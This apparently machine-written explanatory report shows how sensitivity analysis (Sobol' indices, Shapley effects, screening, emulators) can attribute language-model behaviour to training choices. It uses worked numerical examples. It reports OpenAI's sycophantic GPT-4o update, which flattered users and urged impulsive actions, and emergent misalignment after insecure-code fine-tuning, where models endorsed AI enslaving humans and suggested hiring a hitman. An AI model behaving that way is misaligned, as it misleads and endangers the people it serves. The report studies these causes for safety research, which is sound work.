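# Attributing AI model behaviour to training choices with sensitivity analysis

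## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to its training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its habits come from the text it learned from, the settings of the learning procedure, and the later rounds of correction that turned it into an assistant. Attributing behaviour to training choices means working out which of these choices account for something the model does, such as flattering its users or helping with a request it should turn down. Researchers use three main methods. In sensitivity analysis, they vary many choices at once and divide the resulting variation in behaviour among them. In training-data attribution, they trace an output back to particular training examples. In ablation, they remove one part of the training and compare the results.

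In April 2025 OpenAI needed an attribution of this kind quickly. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Monday 28 April OpenAI was rolling the update back. In a first short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to a single cause, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

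OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have tipped the model into sycophancy "when combined". One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy.

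OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into one model, as it did here. Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. But no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem. OpenAI's explanation, worded with "may have" and "likely", is still a judgement, because the company described no experiment that reintroduced the changes singly or in pairs to see which of them caused the sycophancy.

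### How a language model is made

Most commercial developers publish little about their training, so the clearest worked example is an open one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were released with their data, code and intermediate versions. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

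Training starts with *pretraining*. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a very large body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material. Two shorter stages followed, the first rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second in long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has no settled way of behaving as an assistant.

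*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and the model learns to reproduce them. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer and training pushes the model towards the better one.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward for a mathematics problem can be whether the answer is right, but for a chat assistant OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the answer. OpenAI wrote that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour. That weighting is a training choice, and it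 is the one that changed in April 2025.

| Stage | Choices the developer makes | What the Olmo 3 team did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources of text and their proportions, removal of duplicates, architecture, size, learning rate, batch size | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens; peak learning rate 0.0003 (7B model) or 0.0006 (32B model); batches of 4 or 8 million tokens |
| Midtraining and long-context training | Which skills to boost, how early to show the model instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens, with instructions and reasoning traces included on purpose, then 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents |
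| Supervised fine-tuning | Who writes the answers, which tasks to cover, learning rate | Synthetic examples with long reasoning traces for the "Think" models; four candidate learning rates for the 32B model |
| Preference tuning | Which pairs of answers to contrast, learning rate | Contrasting pairs built for the purpose; another sweep over learning rates |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward signals and their weights, prompts, length of the run | Rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following and chat; about 5 days for the 32B Think model, then 21 more for version 3.1 |

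The learning rate in the table is the size of the step the optimiser takes at each update, and the batch size is how much text the model processes between updates. The larger Olmo model has the higher learning rate, the reverse of what one would expect, but Ettinger and colleagues point out that its larger batches partly compensate. So one can't say clearly what the learning rate did without also giving the batch size.

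### Recipes, factors and seeds

A *training recipe* is everything that a developer sets when training a model, including the data, architecture, optimiser settings and fine-tuning steps. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for all the controllable parts of training, including the random seed. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model, so a difference between two trained models may come from the seed rather than from another training choice.

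A *factor* is a training choice that a particular study varies. For example, the learning rate is a factor in a study that tries four learning rates. If a study keeps the learning rate fixed, it is not a factor, and its effect can't be measured from that study.

Many studies vary only fine-tuning choices because fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, and *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute further. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts, whose product is added to the original. The shared inner dimension of the two thin matrices, called the *rank*, determines how many numbers fine-tuning can adjust. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 addition trains about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The rank is itself a training choice that varies between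 research groups. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used rank 16 in their main experiments, with two passes through the data and three seeds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used rank 32, one pass and a single seed.

### Turning conduct into a number

All three methods need a *behaviour measure*, a number that scores how a trained model behaves, rather than an impression such as "the model seems a bit off".

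The *harmfulness score* is the average rating that a second language model, acting as judge, gives to a model's replies to a list of harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful assistance. The judge in *ConceptGuard* (2026) rates from 0 to 1 instead, so a score of 1 is the best possible result in the first study and the worst possible in the second. The score also depends on how the evaluator samples the replies. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, always raised the average harmfulness of the Llama-based models.

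The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. Wang and colleagues search for stock refusal phrases and report the complement, the share of harmful prompts whose replies contain none. This method takes little computation but is rather crude, since it counts a reply that apologises and then helps anyway as a refusal. Domingues and colleagues have the judge model flag refusals instead. A refusal rate on harmful requests is not enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore reports both a harmless-response rate on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate on benign ones.

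The *misaligned-answer rate* comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also told people that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. For a change to count as emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues also require that the bad content lie outside the fine-tuning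 domain and that the change not be a mere loss of competence. Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, but found that a small number of good examples seemed to erase it almost at once, and concluded that some of what researchers observe may come from quirks of the datasets and the evaluation.

To compute the rate, Betley and colleagues put eight open-ended questions to the model, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100. The judge instructions quoted in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ask for one score for alignment with human values and another for coherence. By the usual convention an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence above 50, and the rate is the number of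 such answers divided by the number of coherent ones. *Position* (2026) has a worked case, a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences. It gave 150 answers to each of eight prompts, 1,200 in all; 918 were coherent, 54 of those were misaligned, and the rate was 5.88%. (Divide by all 1,200 and it would be 4.5%.)

The coherence cut-off is needed because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish, which a judge tends to mark as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without the cut-off, the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. Groups also differ in which answers they count. Nghiem and colleagues exclude refusals and answers in code from the calculation, while Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator for behaviours where refusing is the right response.

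The choice of measure matters for attribution because every method explains only the score it is given. Domingues and colleagues warn that misalignment rates depend on the few questions asked, the choice of judge and the thresholds. In their own test, with 3,202 items across eight kinds of bad behaviour, some models had nearly the same overall rate but quite different profiles. If fine-tuning on one dataset made a model deceptive and fine-tuning on another made it abusive, but both versions scored 10%, an analysis of that score would find that the choice of dataset made no difference.

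### Three questions inside "what caused this?"

Given a recipe and a measure, "what caused the sycophancy?" still has at least three readings.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures which training choices matter most across a range of recipes. Suppose OpenAI had trained a few hundred versions of its update, with different weights on the thumbs ratings and different amounts of fresh data, and had scored each one for sycophancy. The analysis would calculate how much of the variance in the scores is due to each choice alone and how much appears only when choices combine. These shares of the variance are called Sobol' indices. They depend on the range of recipes as much as on the model, so a choice that stays fixed throughout gets a share of zero, however much harm it does.

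Training-data attribution is used to identify which conversations or documents in the training data pushed a model towards a particular output, such as a single flattering reply. Its best-known tools are influence functions, which estimate how the output would have changed if one example had counted for slightly less in training. It attributes outputs only to pieces of data, so it can't identify the effect of a setting such as the learning rate.

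An ablation repeats training with one ingredient removed or changed and everything else kept the same, to find out what would have happened without it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used this method to investigate why fine-tuning on harmless data had made models less safe. The possible causes were the new content and the mechanics of fine-tuning itself. The study fine-tuned models on answers that the models had generated themselves, which keeps the mechanics but removes most of the novelty. The harmfulness scores were much lower than after fine-tuning on human-written answers, which points to the content. König and colleagues define the effect of such a change, for one particular recipe, as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it.

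The effect of a training change can depend on the rest of the recipe. In the simplest form of the pattern OpenAI suspected, two changes are each harmless alone but produce sycophancy together. Removing either change from the shipped update eliminates the sycophancy, which makes each look fully responsible. But neither looks responsible when added alone to the old model, because no sycophancy appears. Both experiments are sound, and their results differ because they start from different recipes. A sensitivity analysis over all four combinations would show that much of the effect comes from combining the two changes. A search through the training examples might find some very agreeable conversations with a thumbs-up attached, but it would miss the weighting of the reward signals.

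Which reading is useful depends on the job. A developer with a bad release needs to know what to take out of one particular recipe. An auditor who has to judge a model, or a dataset that a customer wants to fine-tune on, can't rely on reading the data for harmful content, because the insecure-code dataset contains security holes but nothing about enslaving people. The auditor needs to know which features of a recipe are dangerous in general, and which examples to look at first. Researchers mostly want the general account. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists among its priorities how architecture, optimisation, data composition, curriculum and scale shape what a model learns, and what causes emergent misalignment. It also compares the current practice of building frontier AI to alchemy.

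It is too expensive to settle these questions in the obvious way, by training the model repeatedly with different choices. König and colleagues note that developers now make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. The first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model, which is small by commercial standards, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 possible recipes. Training each one once at that price would cost about $2.8 billion, and repeating runs with different seeds would cost more.

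## The case for sensitivity analysis

Scientists who run large simulations have long faced a milder version of this problem. A computer model of a river basin or a nuclear waste store can be slow to run, has many uncertain inputs, and has equations too complex for anyone to tell which inputs matter by reading them. Researchers developed *global* sensitivity analysis for such models. It varies all the inputs together across their full ranges.

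The statistics behind sensitivity analysis are older than computers. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) suggests 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of how strongly one variable depends on another when the relation between them is not a straight line. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, and factorial designs, which vary several factors together in planned combinations, came into wide use in the 1950s. In the 1970s Cukier and co-workers developed a method for computer models based on Fourier analysis, which was used mainly by chemists.

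The version of sensitivity analysis that most people now mean comes from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. His *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990) proved a theorem that splits a function into a sum of simpler functions, and proposed estimating the importance of any group of inputs by random sampling. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he called the indices that measure this importance "more or less evident" and considered the sampling algorithm the real breakthrough. The algorithm needs only the function's values, so an analyst can apply it to a program without knowing how the program works inside. *Global sensitivity indices for the investigation of nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 2005) describes the object of study as a function given by a formula or as a "black box". In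 an early trial, reported in *Sensitivity analysis for nonlinear mathematical models* (Saltelli and Sobol', 1995), the method succeeded on models with four or eight variables where other available methods did not apply.

### A training run as a black box

A training run fits this description fairly well. The developer sets a recipe, pays for the run, and gets a model whose behaviour can be scored. Nobody can derive the misaligned-answer rate from the recipe with pen and paper. The inputs need not be physical quantities. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, a position paper by Razavi, Jakeman and 24 other researchers in the field, counts structural choices and assumptions among the "factors" that an analyst may vary. By that definition, the choice of dataset is a factor just as the learning rate is.

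This report bases the analogy on arguments that the developers of sensitivity analysis made about simulators. Neither Sobol' nor Razavi and colleagues apply it to the safety of language models. The closest they come is proposing to use sensitivity analysis on neural networks, to find out which input features a trained network relies on or which of its neurons are redundant. *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, a tribute by Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), extends the idea to explainable AI, which also concerns what drives the output of a finished model. The closest work on training is about tuning, such as *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022).

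Most simulators are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output, whereas the result of a training run also depends on its random seed. Sensitivity analysis has roots in handling this kind of randomness, because it grew out of Fisher's experimental design, which dealt with noisy field and laboratory experiments.

Most people who test the effect of inputs start from a standard setting and change one input at a time, resetting each before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) criticises this practice with a geometric argument. The possible settings of the inputs can be represented as a cube with the standard setting at the centre. Changing one input at a time only moves along the axes, so every test point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a disc that covers 79% of a square.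 With ten, it fills about 0.25% of the cube, which is why Saltelli (2016) writes that the usual analysis leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

That figure is a little unfair, since it measures volume rather than how much the analyst fails to learn. If the factors' effects add up, changing them one at a time reveals everything, however much of the space goes unexplored. The argument holds when factors interact, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its April 2025 update, because an analyst who only changes one factor at a time can't see an interaction.

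### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the behaviour measure and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ the factors. Suppose that each factor takes its value at random, independently of the others, from a distribution that the analyst has chosen. (The randomness is a device for covering the space of recipes. It does not mean that developers pick recipes by lottery.) Sobol's theorem allows us to write Y as a sum of terms:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

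The constant f₀ is the average of Y over all recipes. The *main effect* of a factor is the average of Y among the recipes that share one value of that factor, minus the overall average. Writing E(Y | Xᵢ) for the average of Y at a given value of Xᵢ:

fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E(Y | Xᵢ) − f₀

The *interaction* of two factors is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting the two main effects:

fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E(Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − fᵢ(Xᵢ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ) − f₀

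Interactions of three or more factors follow the same pattern. With n factors, there are 2ⁿ terms in all, so two factors give four terms and ten give 1,024.

Each term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own factors. If the factors are independent, it follows that no two terms are correlated. So when one squares both sides and takes averages, all the cross-products vanish and only the variances of the separate terms are left:

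Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₙ

Here Vᵢ is the variance of fᵢ, Vᵢⱼ the variance of fᵢⱼ, and so on. The method rests on this identity, which splits the total variance into parts that each belong to one factor or one particular combination of factors. Dividing each part by the total gives the *Sobol' indices*, which add up to 1 and measure the importance of each factor or combination.

Ten factors would have 1,023 indices, too many to estimate or to read, so analysts usually report two numbers per factor. The *first-order index* is the share of the variance that the factor explains on its own:

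Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

(This is Pearson's measure from 1905 in modern notation.) The *total-effect index* adds every interaction in which the factor takes part:

Tᵢ = E(Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)) / Var(Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except Xᵢ. The numerator measures how much Y varies as Xᵢ changes with the other factors held fixed, averaged over the settings of those factors.

For independent factors, the first-order index never exceeds the total-effect index, and the difference between them is the part of a factor's influence that comes only from interactions with other factors. If the first-order indices add up to 1, there are no interactions. Sobol′ gives an example from chemistry where interactions matter. If two inputs are the amounts of two elements, and each has a small index on its own but their joint index is large, then a compound containing both is probably what matters.

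### Two factors worked through

Take an invented study with two factors. D is the fine-tuning data, with D = −1 for a harmless dataset and D = +1 for one that contains many bad examples. L is the learning rate, with L = −1 for a low value and L = +1 for a high one. All four recipes are equally likely, which makes D and L independent. Suppose that the misaligned-answer rate, in per cent, follows the formula

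Y = 20 + 8D + 2L + 4DL

| | Low learning rate (L = −1) | High learning rate (L = +1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data (D = −1) | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Bad data (D = +1) | 22 | 34 | 28 |
| Average | 18 | 22 | 20 |

The averages in the margins give the main effects. Models trained on the bad data have an average rate of 28, which is 8 above the overall average of 20, and models trained on the harmless data are 8 below it, so the main effect of D is 8D. The column averages are 2 above and 2 below the overall average, so the main effect of L is 2L. In the worst cell, the overall average and both main effects add up to 20 + 8 + 2 = 30, but the actual rate is 34. The 4-point difference is the interaction, and repeating the calculation in the other cells shows that the interaction term is 4DL.

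D, L and their product DL each equal +1 in half the recipes and −1 in the other half, so each has a variance of 1. The variance of each term is therefore the square of its coefficient, which gives 64, 4 and 16, for a total of 84. The same total can be calculated from the table. The four cells differ from 20 by −6, −10, +2 and +14, and the squares of these differences are 36, 100, 4 and 196, which average 84.

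| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone (first-order index of D) | 64 | 0.76 |
| Learning rate alone (first-order index of L) | 4 | 0.05 |
| Interaction of the two | 16 | 0.19 |
| All | 84 | 1.00 |

The total-effect index of D is (64 + 16)/84 = 0.95 and that of L is (4 + 16)/84 = 0.24. Their sum, 1.19, exceeds 1 because both include the interaction. The formula for the total effect gives the same value for L. On harmless data, switching the learning rate moves Y between 14 and 10, a variance of 4. On bad data, it moves Y between 22 and 34, a variance of 36. The average of the two variances is 20, and 20/84 is 0.24.

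The first-order indices alone make the learning rate look almost irrelevant, because they average its effect over the two datasets. A high learning rate adds 12 points to the misaligned-answer rate on the bad data and subtracts 4 points on the harmless data. These opposite effects offset each other in the average, so the columns differ by only 4 points. The total-effect index is five times as large as the first-order index (20/84 against 4/84) because it also includes the interaction between learning rate and data.

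By contrast, suppose a developer changes one factor at a time, starting from harmless data and a low learning rate, where the measured rate is 14. Switching only the data raises it to 22, and raising only the learning rate lowers it to 10. The developer would then see the high learning rate as a mild safety improvement and expect the combination to give 14 + 8 − 4 = 18, but it actually gives 34.

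The total-effect index also helps an analyst decide which factors to stop varying. If a factor's index is close to zero, the analyst can fix it at a convenient value and use no more runs on it. Sobol′ proved that the resulting error, as a share of the total variance, is at least the factor's total effect, and that for a randomly chosen fixed value it is less than three times the total effect more than half the time. In the example, fixing the learning rate at either value produces an error of 0.48, twice its total effect of 0.24, so the analyst shouldn't fix it, despite its first-order index of only 0.05.

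Razavi and colleagues hope that few factors will need such attention. They cite a rule of thumb, which they call the "sparsity of factors", that very often only a small subset of the inputs has a significant influence on a given output. This rule is based on simulators and would need to be tested on training recipes.

The indices have no sign, so with an index of 0.76 for the data, an analyst still has to look at the main effect to see which dataset is the bad one. The indices also do not show whether the variation is large enough to matter. If the formula were 20 + 0.08D + 0.02L + 0.04DL, all four recipes would produce nearly the same rate, but the indices would not change. An analyst should therefore report the shares together with the variance or, better, its square root, which is 9.2 percentage points in the example.

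The answer also depends on which outcome one chooses to explain. Razavi and colleagues point out that an analysis of failure probabilities or extreme outcomes can give different results from an analysis of averages. Suppose that the developer refuses to release any model with a misaligned-answer rate above 30%, and let the outcome be 1 for a model that exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Only the combination of bad data and a high learning rate exceeds it. This outcome equals (1 + D + L + DL)/4. The three terms after the constant have equal variances, so data, learning rate and their interaction now each account for a third of the total variance, and the two factors have the same total effect, 0.67. The recipes and models are the same, but for a developer with a hard limit the learning rate matters as much as the data.

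### The indices depend on the chosen ranges

To compute Sobol' indices, the analyst has to choose which values each factor can take and how likely each value is. Critics object that this choice is often a guess and that the results depend on it. They are right about the dependence, and the example shows how strong it can be. D, the amount of bad data, can be allowed to vary continuously, with the same formula for the misaligned-answer rate. The study can then use two values of D that are closer and closer together, while L keeps its two values.

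| Settings of D | Variance of Y | First-order, D | First-order, L | Interaction | Total effect, D | Total effect, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 84 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| −0.25 and +0.25 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

With the full range, the data on its own explains sixteen times as much variance as the learning rate (64 against 4). With a quarter of the range, the two explain equal amounts, and with a tenth, the learning rate dominates. Models learn the same way in every row; only the range differs. The position of the range matters too. If D takes the values 0.5 and 1, which are as close together as −0.25 and +0.25, the learning rate's first-order index is 0.83 instead of 0.44, because the learning rate has a larger effect when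 there is a lot of bad data.

This also happens outside toy formulas. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) generated many plausible distributions for the parameters of a rice-growing model and carried out a Sobol' analysis for each one.

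The first reply is that the dependence is appropriate. "How much does the data matter?" has no answer until someone says which datasets are in play. The bottom row of the table applies to a developer who would never use more than a trace of bad data, and for that developer the learning rate matters most. The top row applies to an auditor who has to deal with whatever customers upload. Other methods have the same dependence. The result of removing one ingredient from one recipe also depends on the amount removed and on the rest of the recipe, though this is easier to overlook. I see no answer to this reply for a critic who wants one number that holds for all recipes, because the table shows that no such number exists.

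The second, practical reply is to test how far the indices move when the input distributions change. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, worked out how to do this without further runs. They suggest starting with a wide interval for each input and putting more probability near the best guess. Once the indices are computed, their method searches for the change in the distributions that would shift a given index the most. It then recalculates the indices by reweighting the existing runs, and stops when the reweighting makes the estimates too noisy.

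For two-valued factors, the same reweighting needs only arithmetic. If one recipe in four used the bad data, instead of one in two, the average rate in the four original cells would be 0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 10 = 16 at the high learning rate and 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 14 = 16 at the low learning rate. The first-order index of L would drop to zero. Its total effect would still be 0.20, close to the original 0.24, so in this example the total effect still supports the conclusion that the learning rate matters. But reweighting covers only the values that the study tried, so it can't show what happens with twice as much bad data if nobody trained such a model.

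### When the factors are not independent

The variance identity holds because the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, which requires independent factors. But developers often change several training choices together. The larger Olmo 3 model, for instance, had both a higher learning rate and larger batches than the smaller one. Razavi and colleagues warn that ignoring correlations among inputs can bias or even falsify the results of a sensitivity analysis. They also separate correlation from interaction, which are easy to confuse. Training choices are correlated if people tend to make them together, even if the effect of each doesn't depend on the other, as it would if they interacted.

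The indices become misleading if developers who use the bad data also tend to choose the high learning rate. If the formula for Y stays the same but D and L have the same sign in three quarters of the recipes, the variance of Y becomes 96. The average rate is 31 with the bad data and 13 with the harmless data, so D explains a variance of 81, or 0.84 of the total. The averages for the high and low learning rates are 28 and 16, so L explains 36, or 0.38. These two "shares" add up to 1.22, even without the interaction, because D and L are correlated and each one's index includes some of the other's effect. The total effects, 0.63 for D and 0.16 for L, are also smaller than the first-order indices, which can't happen when the factors are independent.

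Statisticians have tried to repair the decomposition itself. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two problems with the main attempt. This method can give a factor negative importance, which ranks it below a factor with no effect. It also fails if some combinations of factors never occur. Missing combinations are likely in training, because a developer may know that a certain learning rate makes a certain architecture fail and never combine them.

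Owen and Prieur argue for a different solution, the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the factors and the earnings are the variance they explain. If we learn the factors' values one at a time, a factor's contribution is how much the explained variance grows when we learn its value. Its *Shapley effect* is the average of this contribution over all possible orders.

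With two factors there are two orders. In the correlated example, D contributes 81 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, because L has already explained 36 of the 96. The average is 70.5, or 0.73 of the variance. L contributes 36 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, which averages to 25.5, or 0.27. The two shares add up to 1 again, and no Shapley effect can be negative, since learning one more factor never reduces the variance explained.

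When factors are independent, the Shapley effect of each one is the variance of its main effect plus an equal share of the variance from every interaction it takes part in. In the original example, this is 64 + 8 = 72 for D and 4 + 8 = 12 for L, or 0.86 and 0.14 of the total variance. Owen and Prieur show that, for independent factors, the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order index and the total effect.

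Shapley effects also exist when some combinations of training choices are impossible. Suppose that training fails whenever a developer combines the bad data with the high learning rate, and that the other three recipes are equally common. An analyst who holds D at +1 then can't vary L, so the usual sampling algorithm fails, but the Shapley effects are well defined, at 0.66 for the data and 0.34 for the learning rate.

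However, a Shapley effect is harder to interpret as a cause. Suppose that the learning rate had no effect, so that Y = 20 + 8D, but developers still paired it with the data as before. Knowing the learning rate would still help to predict Y, because it is a clue to which data the developer used, and its Shapley effect would be 0.125. Owen and Prieur derive the same result for normally distributed inputs. This is reasonable for dividing up predictive power, but it could mislead a safety team, since lowering the learning rate would not change Y. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) identifies the underlying limitation, which is that Shapley effects can't separate interaction from dependence. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares them with an alternative that reports several indices for each factor, some that include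 what it shares with correlated factors and some that exclude it.

Researchers who train models specifically for the study have a better reply. The method only needs settings to vary independently across the recipes in the study, and the researchers choose those recipes. In the example, it is enough to train all four combinations equally often, whatever other developers tend to do. Where two settings have to move together, researchers can often redefine them, for example by varying the learning rate as a multiple of the value that suits each batch size. The difficulty remains for anyone who works with models that others have already trained, because they cannot choose how the settings were combined.

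## Making sensitivity analysis affordable

Sobol' indices are averages over the whole space of recipes, so estimating them directly takes many training runs. In the standard sampling scheme, the analyst draws N random recipes (set A) and another N independent ones (set B). For each of the k factors, the analyst makes a copy of A that takes that factor's values from B. This gives k + 2 sets of N recipes, which require N(k + 2) training runs. With 10 factors and N = 500, the total is 6,000 runs.

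Each hybrid recipe gives two comparisons. It differs from its partner in A only in factor i, so half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the numerator of the total-effect index. It shares only factor i with its partner in B, so the correlation between their scores estimates the first-order index. In the earlier example, Y = 20 + 8D + 2L + 4DL, where D is the data and L the learning rate. In half the pairs for L, both recipes have the same learning rate, so their scores are equal. In the other half, the squared difference is 16 on harmless data and 144 on bad data. The average over all pairs is 40. Half of that is 20, and dividing by the variance of 84 gives a total-effect index of 0.24, as before.

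*Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* notes that the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. Even at N = 500, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.045, so the learning rate's first-order index of 0.05 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Whether 6,000 training runs are affordable depends on the cost of each run. At about $2 per GPU-hour, training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model costs about $2.75 million, so 6,000 such runs would cost about $16.5 billion. At the same rate, 6,000 LoRA fine-tunings of a small model, taking one GPU-hour each, would cost $12,000. Direct sampling is therefore far too expensive for pretraining large models but already feasible for studying some fine-tuning choices. For cases in between, we can use several cost-saving methods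 developed by people who work with slow simulators.

### Screening and grouping

The screening method that the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991 needs the fewest runs. The analyst starts from a random recipe and changes one factor at a time, keeping each change, until every factor has changed once. With k factors, this path takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per factor. Repeating it from r random starts takes r(k + 1) runs, or 110 for ten paths and ten factors. Because the starts differ, each factor is tested with several different settings of the other factors, which doesn't happen when the analyst always returns to a standard recipe.

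For each factor, the analyst then calculates the average size of its effects, ignoring sign, and their spread, measured by the standard deviation. In the example, raising the learning rate changes the misaligned-answer rate by −4 points on harmless data and +12 on bad data. If half the paths raise it on each dataset, the average size and the standard deviation are both 8 points. The spread would be zero without interactions, so this is a clear sign of one. But a factor with more than two settings can also have a large spread because its effect is curved, and Morris screening can't separate this from an interaction. It also can't identify the other factor involved in an interaction.

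Its estimates are also noisy, because each effect is the difference between two single runs. If changing the seed alone moves the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 3.4 points on average, and a factor that does nothing will appear to have an effect of about that size. The method is good for discarding factors whose effects are no larger than this, but it doesn't show how much of the variance each remaining factor explains.

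The analyst can also save runs by varying several factors as a group and computing one index for the group, which Sobol's definition allows. If ten factors form three groups (say, data, optimiser settings and fine-tuning steps), the standard scheme needs 500 × 5 = 2,500 runs instead of 6,000. A factor's total effect can't exceed that of its group, so if a group's total effect is near zero, the analyst can hold all its factors constant.

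### Emulators

An *emulator* is a fast statistical model that the analyst fits to a few compute-intensive runs and uses to predict the results of the rest. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, describes a procedure in which the analyst chooses which settings to run, runs them, fits the emulator, checks its accuracy, and then computes the indices from it. Even a million predictions take little compute, so the number of runs required depends on how many the emulator needs for a good fit rather than on the N(k + 2) formula.

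One common type, *polynomial chaos*, expresses the outcome as a weighted sum of polynomials in the factors. The polynomials are chosen so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The indices can then be calculated from the squared weights, with no sampling. The formula Y = 20 + 8D + 2L + 4DL is already such a sum, and the variances of 64, 4 and 16 were its squared weights. However, an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many runs as weights, and the number of weights grows quickly. With ten factors, there are 66 weights for polynomials up to degree two and 286 for polynomials up to degree three.

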